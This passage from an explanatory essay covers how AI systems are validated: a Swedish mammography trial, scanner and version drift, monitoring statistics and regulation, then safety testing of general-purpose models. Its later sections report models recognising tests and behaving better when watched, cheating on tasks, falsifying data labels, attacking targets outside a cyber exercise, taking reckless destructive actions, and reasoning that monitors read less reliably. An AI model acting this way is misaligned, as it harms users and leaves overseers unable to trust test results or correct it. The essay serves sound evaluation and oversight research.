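Later screening would probably have found some of the other 65 or so cancers. Others might never have caused harm, and finding those could lead to unnecessary treatment. In the position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel considers a real benefit more likely because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. Comparing deaths would provide stronger evidence, but the trial did not measure them.

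The trial tested radiologists and software together, so it does not show how well Transpara would do alone. But its results do reflect how these radiologists behaved. If some of them trusted the program too much and missed cancers as a result, those cancers are among the 82. The researchers could count them without knowing which features Transpara uses. The trial is good evidence that hospitals using Transpara this way in Swedish screening can save almost half the reading work without a large increase in missed cancers.

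### Other versions, scanners and clinics

All the women in the trial attended the same national screening programme, and the researchers used one make of mammography machine and version 1.7 of Transpara. By the time the main results appeared in January 2026, version 2.1 had been available for more than a year.

Hospitals can't repeat a two-year trial for every update, but they can run the old and new versions on old scans. Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026) did this with 117,709 Norwegian examinations in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. The new version gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%. It also gave that score to 31.4% of the women whom radiologists had recalled unnecessarily, up from 25.2%.

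The old version gave the highest score to 90 of 200 interval cancers, and the new one to 89. However, the new version lowered the scores of 24 of those 90 and gave the highest score to 23 others. Two versions with equal sensitivity can therefore miss cancers in different women. The comparison is a good reason to expect the new version to be at least as accurate, but it can't show how radiologists would respond to its scores.

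A change of scanner can have a larger effect. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (Blum, Morant and colleagues, 2026) tested another commercial program on 22,673 Swiss mammograms from three types of machine. With the same threshold for all three, the program flagged about 90% of the cancers on the Siemens and GE machines but only 66% on the Philips one, where its scores were generally lower. A separate threshold for the Philips machine raised this to 77%. The Philips group had only 35 cancers, so the Philips percentages are rough. Blum and colleagues still concluded that clinics may have to stop using AI with some machines.

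Results also depend on how each clinic organises its work. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a 2026 review, reports that recalls fell by 20% in a Danish programme that introduced AI and rose by 13% in a Spanish one. It attributes such differences to where staff set the threshold and how they settle disagreements, rather than to the algorithm.

A clinic that wants to match the Swedish results can close much of this gap without its own trial. It can run the current version silently on its own machines, choose a threshold from the results, and then use the program as the Swedish radiologists did. That would be enough to justify a modest change in who reads which scan, but not to stop radiologists from reading low-risk scans altogether, because every scan in the trial had at least one human reader.

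### Monitoring and its delays

After this testing, the clinic may replace a scanner or install an update, and its patients may change. Staff can detect some of the resulting problems within days, but others take years to detect.

Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 women a week, and its program normally flags 5% of them, or 50. The standard deviation of the weekly number is √(1,000 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 7. An alarm set at three standard deviations above the average would go off when the program flags 71 or more women in a week. Chance alone would cause this less than once every five years. If the rate jumped to 12%, as it did in London, the program would flag about 120 women a week, and the alarm would almost certainly go off in the first week.

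Missed cancers are much harder to monitor. If the clinic has the same rate of interval cancers as the AI group in the Swedish trial, it can expect 81 among the 52,000 women it screens in a year. The standard deviation is about 9, so an alarm set two standard deviations above the average would go off at 99 cancers.

| | Flagged scans | Interval cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 1,000 in a week | 52,000 in a year |
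| Expected number | 50 | 81 |
| Alarm | 71 | 99 |
| Wait for a complete count | One week | Three years from the start of the screening year |

If the program got worse and interval cancers rose by a fifth, the clinic would expect about 97, still below the alarm level, so the alarm would probably not go off even after three years. If ten such clinics pooled their records, they would expect 806 interval cancers and set the alarm at 863. A rise of a fifth would take the total to about 967, well above that level. Pooling makes the alarm more reliable, but it doesn't shorten the wait.

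Counting only the cancers found at screening gives results within months, but it can make a program look much better than it is. In the study of past British scans by Kelly and colleagues, the network's sensitivity was 91.3% when they counted only cancers found at that screening, but 54.1% when they also counted cancers that appeared later, over 39 months of follow-up.

Real recall rates are also less steady than in the example. In London, both the radiologists' and the network's rates varied so much from week to week that Kelly and colleagues warn gradual changes would be hard to detect. A real clinic would therefore have more false alarms or need a higher alarm level.

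Sepsis alerts can also distort the records that hospitals use for monitoring. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if, among other things, a clinician had ordered a culture and antibiotics. If an alert prompts a doctor to order both for a patient who doesn't have sepsis, the false alarm may be recorded as a correct prediction. The number of recorded sepsis cases stayed close to earlier levels at all four health systems, which suggests that this effect was small. Avoiding this problem is one reason to do a silent run before release.

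### What regulators require

American law links the need for testing to whether doctors can see the basis of a recommendation. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that advises doctors from medical device rules if the doctors can independently review the reasons for its advice. Opaque software and software that analyses medical images do not qualify. Manufacturers of such software need clearance or approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). They most often get it by showing that their device is as safe and effective as a similar one already on the market, which usually does not require a randomised trial.

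The FDA also has a procedure for models that change. Its current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan for Artificial Intelligence-Enabled* (2025), allows a manufacturer to submit a plan for future changes with its original application. The plan should describe the changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their likely effects (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan for AI-enabled device software*). For example, a manufacturer might plan to retrain a mammography program on scans from a new machine and release the new version only if its sensitivity on a fixed set of test cases does not fall. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it covers without a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

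This is outcome validation with the criteria fixed in advance, which makes it harder for a manufacturer to choose a favourable test afterwards. It works only if the test cases are good enough. For instance, testing on old scans without interval cancers would not have shown that the new version of Transpara did no better than the old one on those cancers.

The European Union's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to design them so that users can interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state how accurate the system is and when it may fail. The Act does not specify whether this requires an explanation of each output or whether good information about test results and limits is enough. For some high-risk uses, such as deciding who gets a loan, people affected by a decision will also have a right to an explanation of the system's role in it.

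These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amendment had postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists directly, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. Manufacturers of medical AI must still follow the EU's medical device rules, which require clinical evidence before sale and monitoring afterwards.

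## Does outcome testing work for general-purpose AI systems?

Transpara reads mammograms and Epic's model scores the risk of sepsis, so testers know what a case looks like and what counts as a mistake. General-purpose systems such as Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini have no such fixed task. The same model may translate a letter and reorganise a company's database. These systems also increasingly work as agents, which carry out a task in many steps with tools such as a web browser. An agent's mistakes can include deleting a file as well as giving a wrong answer.

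### A success rate without a population

The guarantee for held-out tests assumes that the test cases and later cases come from the same distribution. A general-purpose system has no single distribution because every user brings a different mixture of tasks.

Suppose a system succeeds on 98% of emails, 80% of software bugs and 50% of contracts. It will succeed 92.9% of the time in an office whose work is 80% emails, 15% bugs and 5% contracts, but only 63.8% of the time at a firm whose work is 10% emails, 30% bugs and 60% contracts. Each figure is correct only for that mix of tasks, so neither is the system's overall accuracy.

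The mixture also changes in response to the system. Suppose a new version raises the three rates to 99%, 90% and 70%, and the office responds by giving it more difficult work. If the mixture becomes 50% emails, 20% bugs and 30% contracts, the overall success rate falls to 88.5%, even though the new version is better at all three tasks.

A firm that knows what it will use a general-purpose system for can test it on a random sample of last month's tasks. The developer cannot do the same for everyone who might use the system, so it publishes benchmark scores instead.

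### Freelance projects as a test

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is one of the more realistic benchmarks. It tests AI agents on freelance projects that clients had paid for. An agent succeeds on a project if evaluators judge its work at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects in October 2025. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

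This is a fairly pure form of outcome validation, since only the finished work counts. The rise from 2.5% to 41.3% is far too large to be an accident of scoring, and is good evidence that agents have become much better at this kind of work. But Fable 5.2's probability of success on a client's next project may differ from 41.3%, because it depends on how that client's projects compare with those in the index, which are not a random sample of anyone's future work.

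The score is most useful to a client who can check the result. Suppose a professional charges $500 for a project, an agent's attempt costs $30, and checking it costs $20. If the agent succeeds 41.3% of the time, a client who tries it first and hires the professional only when it fails pays an average of $50 + 0.587 × $500, or about $344. That is less than the professional's $500 fee, even though the agent fails more than half the time.

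Outcome testing works when the client catches the failures, as a proof checker rejects bad proofs. But a client who cannot see that her new website exposes her customers' passwords will accept it as a success. A score that counts failed projects also gives an unfinished video the same weight as a wiped hard disk.

### Failures too rare to count

Before releasing a model, developers would like to know how often it will fail in the worst ways. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on how the company tested the model, describes an attempt to estimate this rate by simulation. The team collected 54,218 tasks that OpenAI staff had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. They kept each conversation up to the last turn and had a new model take that turn, while another AI system simulated the tools' responses. An AI monitor then rated any misconduct from 0 to 4. Level 3 means the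 model did something a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking. Level 4 means the action was part of a broader plan against the user's or developer's intentions.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol (older) | GPT-6 Astra (newer) |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with a flag at level 1 or 2 | 19.46% | 13.62% |
| Tasks with a flag at level 3 or above | 73 (0.135%) | 34 (0.063%) |
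| Tasks with a flag at level 4 | 0 | 0 |

Chance would rarely produce a drop from 73 flags to 34, so the simulation is good evidence that the monitor finds serious misconduct less often in Astra. The zeros for level 4 behaviour are much weaker evidence, because by the rule of three the true rate could still be about 1 in 18,000 tasks. At that rate, a million such tasks a day would produce about 55 cases.

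Even this limit assumes that the monitor misses nothing and that outside users' tasks resemble those of OpenAI's staff. OpenAI treats the results mainly as a sign of the risk from internal use, because outside use differs. The monitor judged misconduct from the chain of thought, the text a model writes while working towards an answer. OpenAI found in other tests that Astra's chain of thought reveals less about misconduct than Sol's, so some of the drop in flags could come from misconduct that was harder to see.

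Some failures are so harmful that it would be unacceptable to measure their rate by counting them in use. If a failure rate of one in ten million would be too high, testers would need about 30 million realistic cases without a failure to be 95% confident that the true rate is lower.

### Arguing from several kinds of evidence

Engineers in aviation and nuclear power face the same problem, and they write safety cases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) defines these as comprehensive, structured, evidence-based arguments about risk. OpenAI proposes that developers be required to write structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model, in which the model is trained by rewarding successful attempts at tasks. It describes full safety cases as a goal to work towards, and acknowledges that making them as rigorous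 as those for aircraft or reactors is hard because each new level of capability brings unplanned complexity.

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, sets out what such a case would have to establish about one danger. The danger is that a model might try to undermine its developers' means of aligning and controlling it or its successors. According to Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), a developer has to be able to say with confidence that:

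- training did not reward such behaviour;
- strong tests, including attempts to provoke it, suggest that the model has no tendency towards it;
- the model never attempted it while the developer's staff were using it;
- the developer would detect reasoning that led to it.

Only the claims about tests and staff use are outcome validation. The others concern how the model was developed and whether people can read its reasoning. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes a similar mix of fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits in which testers search for bad behaviour.

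Combining evidence can support a much lower estimate of risk than testing alone, but only if the safeguards fail for different reasons. Suppose a model attempts something seriously harmful in at most 1 in 18,000 tasks, and a monitor stops 99% of attempts. If the monitor's misses are unrelated to the model's attempts, harm occurs in at most 1 in 1.8 million tasks. But if the model mostly misbehaves when its reasoning shows no sign of it, the monitor might stop only half of the attempts, and the limit would be 1 in 36,000. The first limit is 50 times lower because it assumes the failures are independent, and counting the model's and the monitor's failures separately would not test that assumption.

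### Tests that a model can recognise

A retina network cannot distinguish test photographs from those taken in routine care, but a language model can often recognize a test because the scenario may contain odd details or resemble published benchmarks. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, though the term need not imply awareness in any richer sense. They usually measure it by how often a model's chain of thought includes a statement that the situation may be a test.

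The rates vary greatly with the test. In the simulation with staff tasks, OpenAI found such reasoning in 9.6% of Astra's runs and 2.8% of Sol's, compared with 0.76% of the original conversations, which came from several models. In Apollo Research's more artificial scenarios, it appeared in 41.1% of Astra's runs at one setting and 50.6% at a setting that allows more reasoning. Anthropic also reports significant rates for Claude Mythos 5 in its June 2026 system card, and says the model does not always put its recognition into words. Anthropic found significantly more statements of this recognition in Claude Sonnet 5 than in earlier models.

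A model's score on an ordinary ability test can also become unreliable if the model recognises the test. BrowseComp measures how well models find obscure information on the web, and its answers have leaked onto web pages that a model may find while searching. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes another form of leakage, in which the model identified the benchmark and obtained the answers.

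With safety tests, the damage is to the assumption that tested cases resemble later ones. Let q be the share of test cases that a model treats as tests, a its failure rate on those cases, and b its failure rate on cases it treats as real. Then

failure rate in testing = q × a + (1 − q) × b

Suppose a model never fails on tasks it recognises as tests but fails on 2% of other tasks. Testers will measure a failure rate of 1% if the model recognises half of the tests, and 0.1% if it recognises 95% of them. In use, where almost every task is real, the failure rate will be close to 2%. The signs of a test are a cue the model can rely on, like the ink on the skin lesions.

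Testers can discard the runs in which the model mentions a test. When OpenAI kept only the tasks where neither model mentioned one, Astra still had about 57% fewer level 3 flags than Sol, so the discarded runs do not explain Astra's better result. But this correction fails if the model often recognises a test without mentioning it. Suppose the model in the example with 95% recognition mentions only half of the tests it recognises. After discarding those runs, testers would measure a failure rate of about 0.2%, still a tenth of the true rate.

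### Whether recognition changes behaviour

A model could also notice a test and behave as it would have anyway, in which case a and b in the formula would be equal and q would not matter. Experiments so far suggest that this sometimes happens, and that when it does not, the error can go in either direction.

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models behaved in safety tests and in similar situations from real use. In each situation, an agent working on a long task came across a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and had to decide what to do. All six models behaved worse in the tests than in real use. The gap was largest for the models that most often misidentified what the test was for. For example, a model that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence might continue despite a warning that it would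 respect in real work.

Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the models. Telling the models that they were being tested made no significant difference. Telling them the test's correct purpose or a false one did change success rates substantially, and the two had opposite effects.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small outside experiment that found the more worrying pattern. Models were given a task with a tempting way to cheat, with and without an opening line about a benchmark that measures agents' behaviour. The line cut Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the result very tentative, and it comes from a single environment. It may be compatible with Hsu and Arnesen's result, because the line gave the models a clue about the benchmark's purpose.

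Bad test results can also be misleading. The UK's AI Security Institute ran Astra through simulated cybersecurity exercises. OpenAI reports that Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. Astra's reasoning often raised the possibility, correctly, that the environment was simulated. If Astra attacks only when it correctly identifies the environment as simulated, the test exaggerates the danger. The institute does not yet know whether this is the case, and notes that other developers' models have wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before overstepping their limits.

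### Look inside, or make the tests better

One conclusion is that internal evidence has become necessary. Suppose one model respects restrictions everywhere and another does so only when it recognises a test. If the second recognises every test, the two will produce identical results however many such tests are run, so any evidence that distinguishes them before release has to come from their training or their internals. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives evaluation awareness as one of three reasons why outsiders need more than a finished model to test. The other two are that some of the worst risks arise while a developer is still using a model in-house, and that safety depends on the developer's procedures as well as on the model. Apollo has also argued for deeper access to models' internals.

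The opposing conclusion is that testers should make tests that models cannot tell from real use, and then keep monitoring real use. In the simulation with staff tasks, a judge model that had to pick the real run from a pair wrongly chose Astra's simulated one 42.6% of the time, close to the 50% expected if it could not tell them apart. Hsu and Arnesen's approach is to measure the gap between testing and use directly and track it. If the gap is known and stable, test results can be useful even when models recognise the tests, just as a clinic can use a miscalibrated probability once it knows the correction.

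Realistic tests and monitoring seem sufficient for failures that are fairly common and repairable, such as an agent giving a scheduled program more permissions than it needs, because developers will see enough of them in use to correct their estimates. The argument for internal evidence is stronger for failures that must not happen even once, because there are no real cases to compare with the test results. But interpretability methods have trouble certifying what a feature means even in small language models, and a detector of hidden intentions would itself need testing on models whose intentions people already knew.

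### What developers do with internal evidence

Anthropic has gone furthest in using the values a model computes internally. Yalvaçer explains in *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* that the company searched these values in Claude Mythos Preview for signs that the model recognised a test without saying so, and studied what happened when researchers suppressed them. If a model then behaves worse, this suggests that its good results depended partly on recognising the test. The method is an ordinary behavioural test with one internal condition changed, so researchers do not need to understand everything the model computes. However, suppression may disturb other things, so a change in behaviour is not conclusive.

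Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of users' goals. Testing revealed these actions, and Anthropic's interpretability analyses added evidence about their cause by indicating that the model represented them as transgressions while taking them. This counts against the explanation that the model simply failed to register that the actions were wrong. Anthropic released the model with this finding in its assessment.

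OpenAI relies more on the chain of thought, which is easier to read than internal values but may leave out what matters. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, by November 2026 the company had separate safeguards for research, staff use and release, with alignment tests and close monitoring during staff use. Its Astra model did better than Sol in most tests of behaviour, but Astra's reasoning had become substantially less useful for detecting misconduct. OpenAI still released Astra because of the behavioural results, and added monitoring of all outside use in which the model operates tools. It warned that if later models decline in the same way, it would soon be much less confident that its current monitors could detect many kinds of misconduct. It said it was investigating methods based on internal values as an alternative.

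Those behavioural results also have limits. Apollo Research had access to a near-final version of Astra for three days, and could read its chain of thought for two of them. In one scenario the model falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. Apollo concluded that low rates of misconduct were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment, because it had so little time and the model so often recognised that it was being tested. In November 2026 another research organisation, Transluce, agreed to spend six weeks inside OpenAI examining how well the tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation (*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*).
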